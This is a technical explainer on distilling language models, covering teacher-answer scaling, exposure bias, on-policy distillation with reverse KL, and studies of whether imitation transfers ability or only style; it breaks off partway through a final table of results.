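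Next, it makes sense to train on those answers several times before paying for more, at least when they are long reasoning traces. The extra passes use more computation but no additional teacher tokens.

After that, the choice is between new questions and new answers to the old ones. Liu and colleagues tried to settle it with a regression on their seven files:

accuracy = a × log₂(number of prompts) + b × log₂(answers per prompt) + c

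They found a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, and concluded that adding prompts probably helps more than adding answers. The researchers first rescaled both quantities to have the same spread across the files, so a = 4.8 doesn't mean that doubling the prompts adds 4.8 points. The number of prompts varied more than the number of answers, so the advantage of doubling prompts over doubling answers is probably smaller than the coefficients suggest. Seven files are also very few for estimating three numbers, especially since prompts and answers increased together in some of them.

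A teacher's answer costs the same whether the question is old or new, and a model can write a new question for a fraction of that cost, but good questions are hard to find. When Guha and colleagues drew coding questions from their sixteen best sources instead of the best two, the average score fell from 41.3 to 36.4. New questions are therefore the better choice while a good source lasts. Once it runs out, more answers to the same questions will probably help more than questions from a worse source. The developer should request these extra answers for the hard problems and ask for different approaches.

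A weaker teacher would supply more answers for the same money, but Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest that the teacher shouldn't be too weak. Their student averaged 26.1% on three benchmarks after training on 400 traces from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With traces from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, its average never exceeded 21.6% in the settings they list, even with far larger training files.

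For everyday instructions, where replies are short and a program can't check them, collecting more answers without ranking them is harder to justify, because Li and colleagues' student model gained much more from the same kind of answers once they were ranked.

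## What changes when the student writes and the teacher grades?

Even with a very large set of teacher answers, training differs from use. During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding words, but when it answers a user, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. *KDRL* (2025) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as especially severe for reasoning models because their answers are long.

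### How errors add up

Suppose that at each token, the student has a 1% chance of departing from the kind of text it saw in training. The chance that it writes 200 tokens without departing is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Even if the risk is only one in 10,000 per token, the chance that it completes a 10,000-token reasoning trace without departing is 37%. The student may recover, but it has had little practice, since the teacher's answers rarely contain the student's mistakes and so rarely show how to correct them.

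The same problem affects robots and game-playing programs that learn from expert demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared two guarantees for a task of T steps. If a program has an error rate of ε in the situations that the expert gets into, then

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

There are T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. If the program instead has an error rate of ε in the situations that it gets into itself, then

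extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here u is the most that a single wrong step can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The quadratic growth can actually happen. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which every error persists until a second one cancels it, with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps and 63 in 400. If errors had no after-effects, the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 0.4.

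DAgger gets the better guarantee by letting the program act, asking the expert for the right action in every situation the program reaches, adding these examples to the data and training again. The guarantee is stronger if the expert can recover from the program's mistakes within a few steps, which keeps u small. If even the expert can't recover, u can grow with T, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

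### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic for the loss that language models actually use. The older analysis counted wrong steps. The fine-tuning loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, fits the probability of whole answers. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

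shortfall from the expert ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

R is the highest score a whole answer can get, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The length of the answer doesn't appear as a separate term. If an answer is simply right or wrong, R is 1, and long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones as long as |Π| stays the same. If every token can earn a point, R equals the length, and the shortfall grows linearly with it.

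The main step of the proof is to consider whether the student and the expert disagree anywhere in an answer. Both would write the same text up to the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them writes the answer.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert interactively can do better in general. The student must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. But it must also be able to reproduce the expert exactly, which a small student of a large teacher usually can't, and the expert must be deterministic, whereas a teacher model normally draws its answers at random. With a random expert and a score for every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of their length, even for interactive methods.

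In the experiments, longer episodes had little effect on imitation in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they made it worse in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings of brackets require a more complex network.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to copy but the second is easy. A student that has only demonstrations must learn the hard step, while one that can ask the expert what to do in its own situation can do the first step badly and learn to correct it in the second. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a small language model is in a similar position if it can't copy everything its teacher does. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out how much exposure bias harms such a student.

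### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. A "policy", in reinforcement learning, is a model's way of choosing its next action, and "on-policy" means that the student trains on text from its own current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. The student draws an answer to an instruction, as it would for a user.
2. The teacher processes the instruction and the student's answer, and computes the probability that it would have given each token after the same preceding words. It writes nothing itself, so one pass through the network covers the whole answer.
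3. For each token, the training program subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's.
4. The program changes the student's weights to make a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one. The student then writes new answers with the new weights.

Let p be the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. The usual aim is to reduce the reverse KL, which at each position is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

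reverse KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The program doesn't have to compute the whole sum. The student draws each token with probability p, so log p − log q for the token it drew equals the reverse KL on average.

Suppose the instruction is "Name one healthy habit" and the student answers with two tokens, "Skip breakfast":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log p − log q |
|---|---|---|---|
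| "Skip" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| "breakfast", after "Skip" | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.12 |

The update makes "Skip" much less likely as an opening and "breakfast" slightly more likely after "Skip". The teacher grades "Skip" poorly as an opening, but "breakfast" is an obvious continuation once an answer begins that way.

If the only other possible opening is "Walk", its probability is 0.60 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher. Drawing "Walk" then gives a difference of −0.46, and the update makes "Walk" more likely. The reverse KL for the first token is 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46, or 0.56. It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

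Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows the same pattern in a real answer. The student had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalized most heavily the words that began a wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from everything before it.

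A file of teacher answers would probably never contain "Skip breakfast", so fine-tuning on it would lower the phrase's probability only indirectly. On-policy distillation directly penalizes the mistakes the student actually makes. It also grades every token, whereas a check of the final result gives one grade for the whole answer.

### What the reverse KL favours

In the earlier example, the teacher gives A half the time, B 30% and C 20%. A student that always answers A has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is only log(1/0.5), or 0.69. Reverse KL penalizes the student moderately for leaving out B and C, and much more for writing something the teacher almost never writes. If a student gives a bad answer D 10% of the time and the teacher gives it once in a million, D alone adds 1.15 to the reverse KL.

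In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued that this suits small students. A small model can't reproduce all of a large model's answers, and the forward KL makes it put probability on poor text that the large model would rarely produce. The reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few answers to which the teacher gives high probability, though these aren't necessarily the ones people like best.

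The choice between the two KLs is separate from who writes the answers. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) varied both. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Training on the students' own answers improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The summarisation and arithmetic results used the forward KL, so the reverse KL can't explain those gains. On summarisation, switching from forward to reverse KL made the students' output less varied but often better, especially at high temperature.

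Gu and colleagues tested the reverse KL on following instructions. GPT-4 graded answers to 500 test instructions, and the scores below are percentages of what the human-written reference answers received:

| Student and teacher | Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | MiniLLM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 120M, from GPT-2 1.5B | 41.2 | 44.7 | 58.4 |
| OPT 1.3B, from OPT 13B | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
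| LLaMA 7B, from LLaMA 13B | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

The researchers needed several fixes to make this work. Small students sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly, presumably because a phrase that has already been repeated several times is likely to appear again. Sampling from a mix of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities reduced this problem. The original objective also favoured short or even empty answers until the researchers adjusted it for length.

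Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text. However, the teacher can also assign high probability to repeated phrases.

### What it costs

The best-known cost comparison comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen's developers took one 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teachers' written answers and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and coding questions:

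| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% in 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% in 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. The report interprets this as a sign of greater reasoning potential, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each gain is one problem.

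The 1,800 hours don't include the time spent training the teachers, Qwen's largest models, which its developers had trained partly by reinforcement learning. A company that wants a whole family of models still saves training time, because it can use one teacher for several students.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts collection, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab extrapolated the fine-tuning trend and estimated that reaching 70% with written answers alone would take about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed one-ninth as much computation if the answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to write them.

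These ratios assume a 2-million-prompt training run that nobody carried out, and they leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including those prompts reduces the saving to about fourfold. The lab calculated the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the teacher that actually graded the answers was Qwen3-8B. Qwen had made that model from the same base model as the student, so the two were unusually compatible.

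The lab's cleanest comparison also used closely related models. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. It nearly matched the teacher even when it trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics question. The student can learn this much from one question because it keeps writing new answers, and the teacher grades each one.

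The method can also restore abilities that other training has damaged. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the company knowledge score to 41%.

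Fine-tuning on written answers didn't work as well for this purpose. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions even when it was trained on its own answers. The lab attributes this to small random differences between batches, which change the model slightly, so the stored answers gradually stop matching what it would write now.

### When a good teacher doesn't help

A teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how much the student will learn. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student model after further reinforcement learning. The other was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same distilled family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL in mathematics. The student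 closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL when trained with that teacher, but didn't improve at all with the 7-billion-parameter one.

Li, Zuo and colleagues then made JustRL the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, JustRL lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL. The researchers conclude that the two teachers, both DeepSeek models trained on the same data in the same way, assigned nearly the same probabilities to the student's next token, so the larger one taught it nothing new despite scoring higher.

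Teacher and student must also reason in compatible ways. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of similar ability. One was Qwen's finished model with thinking mode off, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. The student learned more from the second teacher, whose most probable tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start.

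In a successful run, the overlap between the student's 16 most probable tokens and the teacher's rose from about 72% to over 91%. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability, and training on those alone worked about as well as training on all 16. On-policy distillation therefore mostly shifts probability among tokens the student might already have written, and the teacher can't grade a useful idea that the student never writes.

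For this reason, developers usually fine-tune the student on written answers first. In Li, Zuo and colleagues' test, a student first trained on 200,000 answers from the less compatible teacher began the on-policy stage well ahead of a student that had received none, and it stayed ahead throughout. Some of that advantage may simply reflect the extra training. Presenting the same mathematics problems in the format the teacher had seen during its own training also helped.

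### Long answers

On-policy distillation solves the student's exposure bias partly by shifting the problem to the teacher, which now has to grade text it would not have written. Jiang (2026) argues in *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* that the grades become less reliable as the student's answer moves further from how the teacher would approach the task.

Li, Zuo and colleagues measured this by having the teacher take over from the student in answers of more than 16,000 tokens. After the first 1,000 tokens, the teacher finished the problem correctly 37 percentage points more often than the student did. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points. In many answers this long, the student had probably already gone wrong, but those are the cases where it needs help. By then the teacher can no longer recover from the student's mistakes, so u in Ross and colleagues'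 bound is large and the guarantee is weak.

The same limit appeared in training. The student learned slowly when its answers were capped at 500 or 1,000 tokens. Caps of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while with caps of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. The student's uncertainty rose first at the end of its answers and then spread towards the beginning.

Jiang points out a further limit that would remain even with a perfect teacher. Suppose the student makes an error in the fifth line of a proof. The teacher may give a high probability to "Wait" as the next word, and the update makes "Wait" more likely. But the teacher then grades the rest of the student's original proof, so the student learns to interrupt itself without seeing how the correction continues. Jiang and colleagues have proposed that the teacher rewrite the failed answer, keeping its useful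 parts, for the student to train on. This requires the teacher to generate text again, which takes more compute.

A remedy that takes less compute is to stop the student's answers early. Jiang cites two projects that got comparable results with as few as 100 tokens per answer. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports mixed results from training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with full answers and with two ways of shortening them. After 50 steps, all three students scored about 24%. After 250, the student with full answers scored 30.1% and one with shortened answers scored 29.4%, but the other was still at 23.5%. Short answers may therefore be enough for the student to learn how the teacher begins a solution, but not always how the teacher continues it.

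Distillation can also shorten a student's answers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a first attempt to distill mathematical ability into Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed little because the student was already strong. The developers then used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that solved the same problems in about 6,200 tokens, while the student needed about 18,700. With this teacher, the student almost immediately shortened its answers to roughly 6,000 tokens. The student's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, slightly above the teacher's 88.7%, although it received no reward for correct answers.

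### Several specialist teachers

Li, Zuo and colleagues name Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models whose developers use on-policy distillation. Some developers now train several teachers, each a specialist in a subject such as mathematics or coding, and send each of the student's answers to the specialist for that subject. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites such systems from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which distils across several domains.

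The student has only one set of weights, so the specialists' corrections can conflict. Tian and colleagues found little conflict between mathematics and coding. Training on both generally preserved or improved the results of training on each alone. When medicine was combined with either, the updates pushed many layers of the network in increasingly opposing directions as training went on, and the student ended up worse at medicine than if it had learned only from the medical teacher.

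The remedy is to have the other specialist teacher grade the same answer too. A correction to a token's probability counts for more when both teachers would move it in the same direction, and for less when they would move it in opposite directions. The program also removes part of any weight change that conflicts with the other teacher's grading. In the combinations with strong conflict, this raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary multi-teacher training. It requires an additional teacher pass for every answer.

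### The need for the teacher's probabilities

Every version described here needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, but not many of them. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that using one probability per token, for the token the student had drawn, worked about as well as comparing probabilities for the 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. But many closed models return no probabilities, and an API that returns them only for its own model's output can't be used directly to grade the student's text.

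The need for the teacher's probabilities helps explain why the prominent examples come from developers such as Qwen, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, which control their teachers. Researchers are working on versions that don't need probabilities, such as OmniOPD, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites. A closed teacher can still rank the student's answers, as GPT-4 did for *Tuna*, but a ranking doesn't identify which word went wrong.

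## Does imitation pass on ability, or only style?

Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to show that a model close to ChatGPT could be trained for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training their own student models on ChatGPT's answers. People liked the models' answers, but the models' benchmark scores barely changed.

### The False Promise study

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and two LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their imitation data came from the public web: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The researchers trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material in a single pass.

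About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had left out programming and foreign-language prompts because the workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the test may have missed some of the students' weaknesses. The ratings levelled off quickly as the training data grew.

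The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (programming problems), and Natural Questions (factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia). More imitation data did not improve the students' scores and sometimes lowered them, while using a larger base model raised them steadily.

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for Vicuna. LMSYS had rated Vicuna's quality at over 90% of ChatGPT's, but the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 39.2 on five problem-solving benchmarks, only 1.0 point more than its base model. ChatGPT averaged 64.5. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data gained 3.6 points.

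Gudibande and colleagues think the crowd workers missed the gap because the students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. To measure the resemblance, they compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers vary too, so they used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit:

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
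|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Words in common | 19.5% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt share only 49% of their words, so the students' 42.5% overlap with ChatGPT's answers is close to the limit. Apart from the use of lists, most of the resemblance came from the first 20 million tokens of training data.

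One prompt was a question about how a reinforcement learning method improves on an older one. The best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the errors. Imitation also passed on some of ChatGPT's caution, and the students' output became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers.

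### Broad and narrow imitation

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which tries to copy everything a teacher can do, from narrow imitation of a single task. To test the narrow kind, they gave ChatGPT examples drawn from ten Natural Questions items and had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions was:

| Training | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA 13B (%) |
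|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the larger student's gap, while broad imitation widened it.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied dataset, close to the scale of pretraining, and that developers should improve their base models instead. The narrow result may mean less than it seems to, because a file of 6,000 questions can't contain the answers to many of the test questions. The student must have known most of these answers already. It probably learned to give them in a few words, which matters because only exact matches count on the benchmark. The broad data taught it to write long, conversational answers instead, and the researchers suspect that this conflict in style caused some of the losses.

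They mention other reasons for caution. ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. They collected their data in simple ways and used ChatGPT only as a source of answers, although it could also have ranked the students' own answers.

Chia and colleagues consider the training data more important than the base model. Google trained the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on 15 million human-annotated examples covering 1,836 tasks. It averaged 50.8 on the five benchmarks, 29.5 points above its base model and well above Vicuna, but it solved none of the programming problems. Fine-tuning can evidently raise benchmark scores a great deal, though mainly on the kinds of task in the training data.

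### Does copying teach a student to guess?

Imitation might even make a student less truthful, as John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk covered by The Decoder. Suppose the training data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". This example teaches a model to recall the name if its earlier training covered the film, and to make one up otherwise. Because a teacher has usually learned more facts than its student, Schulman predicted that students like Alpaca would hallucinate, or make up facts, more often.

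Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the opposite problem can also occur. If the teacher answers "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered correctly, the student learns to withhold the correct answer. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, and expected imitation to work well for tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt.

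That limit answers an objection a reader posted under the article. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the model with only supervised fine-tuning made up less information than either the base model or the models with reinforcement learning. But OpenAI measured this on tasks like summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts, so the results don't contradict Goldberg.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each factual question, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

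The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes, when its accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. The damage came with longer training. A linear formula described it well, with each share measured as a percentage of the whole file divided by 100:

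accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

By this formula, learning the unknown half of a mixed file lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When the file contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions whose answers the model had reliably known before training fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

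Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. The model then answered 56% to 59% of the test questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. A developer can do the same with imitation data, but must first test what the student model knows.

The slow learning suggests that guessing wasn't the main reason for the poor Natural Questions scores in the False Promise study, since those students trained on their data only once. The risk of guessing is greater for students that train on the same data many times.

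Newer experiments also cast doubt on Schulman's explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. As a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training file fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy stayed stable when the file contained only known facts.

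The researchers then taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented places, accuracy on real ones had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowing, both kinds would have done similar harm. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, replacing more of each name with code reduced the drop step by step, from 10.3 points to 2.1.

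Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between similar facts. In a simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan:

change for Milan = learning rate × effect on "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two names are. When a code replaces Bergadena, the overlap is much smaller, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

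This explains why a student forgets, but it doesn't rule out that the student also learns to guess. Both studies counted wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions it had never been able to answer. A habit of guessing could produce a similar pattern if it depended on how much a new name resembles the ones in training.

The damage from ordinary imitation data is modest. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, and its accuracy on related facts went from 82.0% to 79.5%. Other runs reached up to 86.9% during training, so a little fine-tuning seems to help a model use what it knows before more training starts to lower its accuracy. When they added a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier, frozen copy of the student, final accuracy was 85.2% and the student's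 answers were slightly better.

### Answers that show the working

In the False Promise study, ChatGPT's answers mostly gave conclusions. Microsoft's Orca, also from 2023, was an early attempt to teach more than conclusions by having the teachers, ChatGPT and GPT-4, explain their answers step by step. The student, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, roughly matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Chia and colleagues had found that Vicuna did no better than its base model on the same benchmark.

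The clearest evidence that imitation can pass on more than style came in 2025, when DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these fine-tuned models did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, compared two of these students with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. They also trained their own students on 500,000 R1 traces, using questions from many more fields. The last two benchmarks in the table, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, cover a wide range of academic subjects:

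| Model | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary version | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B student | 46.3 | 89.1 | 56.2 | 29.3 |
| NaturalThoughts Llama 8B student | 48.6 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary version | 34.1 | 69.7 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student | 49.1 | 92.8 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| NaturalThoughts Qwen 7B student | 48.3 | 83.6 | 62.7 | 35.2 |

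Gains of 23 to 40 points in mathematics are far too large to be explained by style. But DeepSeek's Qwen student gained almost nothing on the two broad benchmarks, while students trained on broader questions gained more on those benchmarks and less in mathematics. As in 2023, imitation helped most with the kinds of question in the training data.

A small DeepSeek student went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on the 800,000 examples, according to a Hindustan Times article citing a paper in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The article doesn't identify the paper, the model or the test, so it is hard to tell what the student's starting point was.

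A much smaller experiment is easier to interpret. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They kept all the answers, including the 15% or so that were wrong, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on them for five passes:

| Benchmark | Base model (%) | Student (%) | Student without R1's typical words (%) |
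|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GPQA | 34.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

Other developers had trained three models from the same base by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, and the best of them scored 50.6% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5's release, the student's score rose from 8.3% to about 50%, and training on even 100 of R1's answers was enough to beat all three models.

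The last column of the table shows the results of a test of whether the student had only copied R1's style. Like R1, the student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which hardly occur in the base model's solutions. When Hu and colleagues blocked these words while the student was answering, it still kept about three quarters of its gain on AIME 2024 and over 80% of its gain on GPQA. The student could still go back and check a line without using these words, so the gain that remained suggests it had learned to check its work, and not just to write "wait".

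This makes style harder to separate from ability than it was in 2023. ChatGPT's lists and summaries make an answer look better without making it more accurate. But R1's style includes trying a second approach and looking for mistakes, and a student that copies it solves more problems.

### What changed after 2023

Larger training sets can't be the main explanation. The 920 R1 traces contained about 13 million tokens if they were about as long as the student's own, which averaged 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024. That is less than a tenth of the largest dataset in the False Promise study. The number of examples also predicts ability poorly among reasoning students. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 131,000 traces, including failed ones as examples of what to avoid, and the student matched DeepSeek's student of the same size on MATH-500.

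In 2025, a better base model still helped more than extra imitation data, as Gudibande and colleagues had expected. When Li, Emad and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 1,000 random traces, it scored 63.5% on GPQA, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 48.3% after training on 500,000. Small students may also be unable to make full use of long traces, since *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that they learn better from shorter, simpler ones.

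The traces also help, though perhaps less than you might expect from their length. Li, Emad and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 of R1's answers, once with the traces and once with only the final answers. The student's GPQA score rose from 29.0% to 37.6% with traces and to 34.0% without them. More than half of the gain therefore came from the final answers, which can still include a short explanation. The student trained on full traces also wrote 27 times as much per question, so it costs far more to run.

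Much of a trace's value seems to lie near its beginning. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) trained students on only the first half of each sequence, and the students kept about 91% of their performance in mathematics. This fits Yu and colleagues' conclusion that a student mainly learns how to work through a problem.

Checkable tasks mattered mainly because they shaped the teacher. DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems whose results a program could verify, and this produced a way of working that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 rarely showed. Mathematics also suits imitation because a good method applies to many problems. A student that learns to check its algebra can do so wherever algebra comes up, whereas learning one country's capital doesn't help it name another's.

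The False Promise study was right about factual knowledge and the importance of the base model, but its conclusion that imitation does little for problem solving no longer holds. A capable base model can gain a lot of ability from a small set of answers if those answers include the teacher's reasoning.

### How much was already there?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 high-quality examples and got a competitive assistant. They proposed that a model gets its knowledge and abilities mostly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it little more than the style or format for interacting with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

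Other researchers then used imitation to teach reasoning. The model s1-32B was trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%, according to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025). But the winners of the AI Mathematical Olympiad's second Progress Prize, a contest for AI systems, had used 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems.

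Li, Emad and colleagues tested both the quality and the quantity of examples on the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

| Training data | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 examples selected for s1 | 36.9 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
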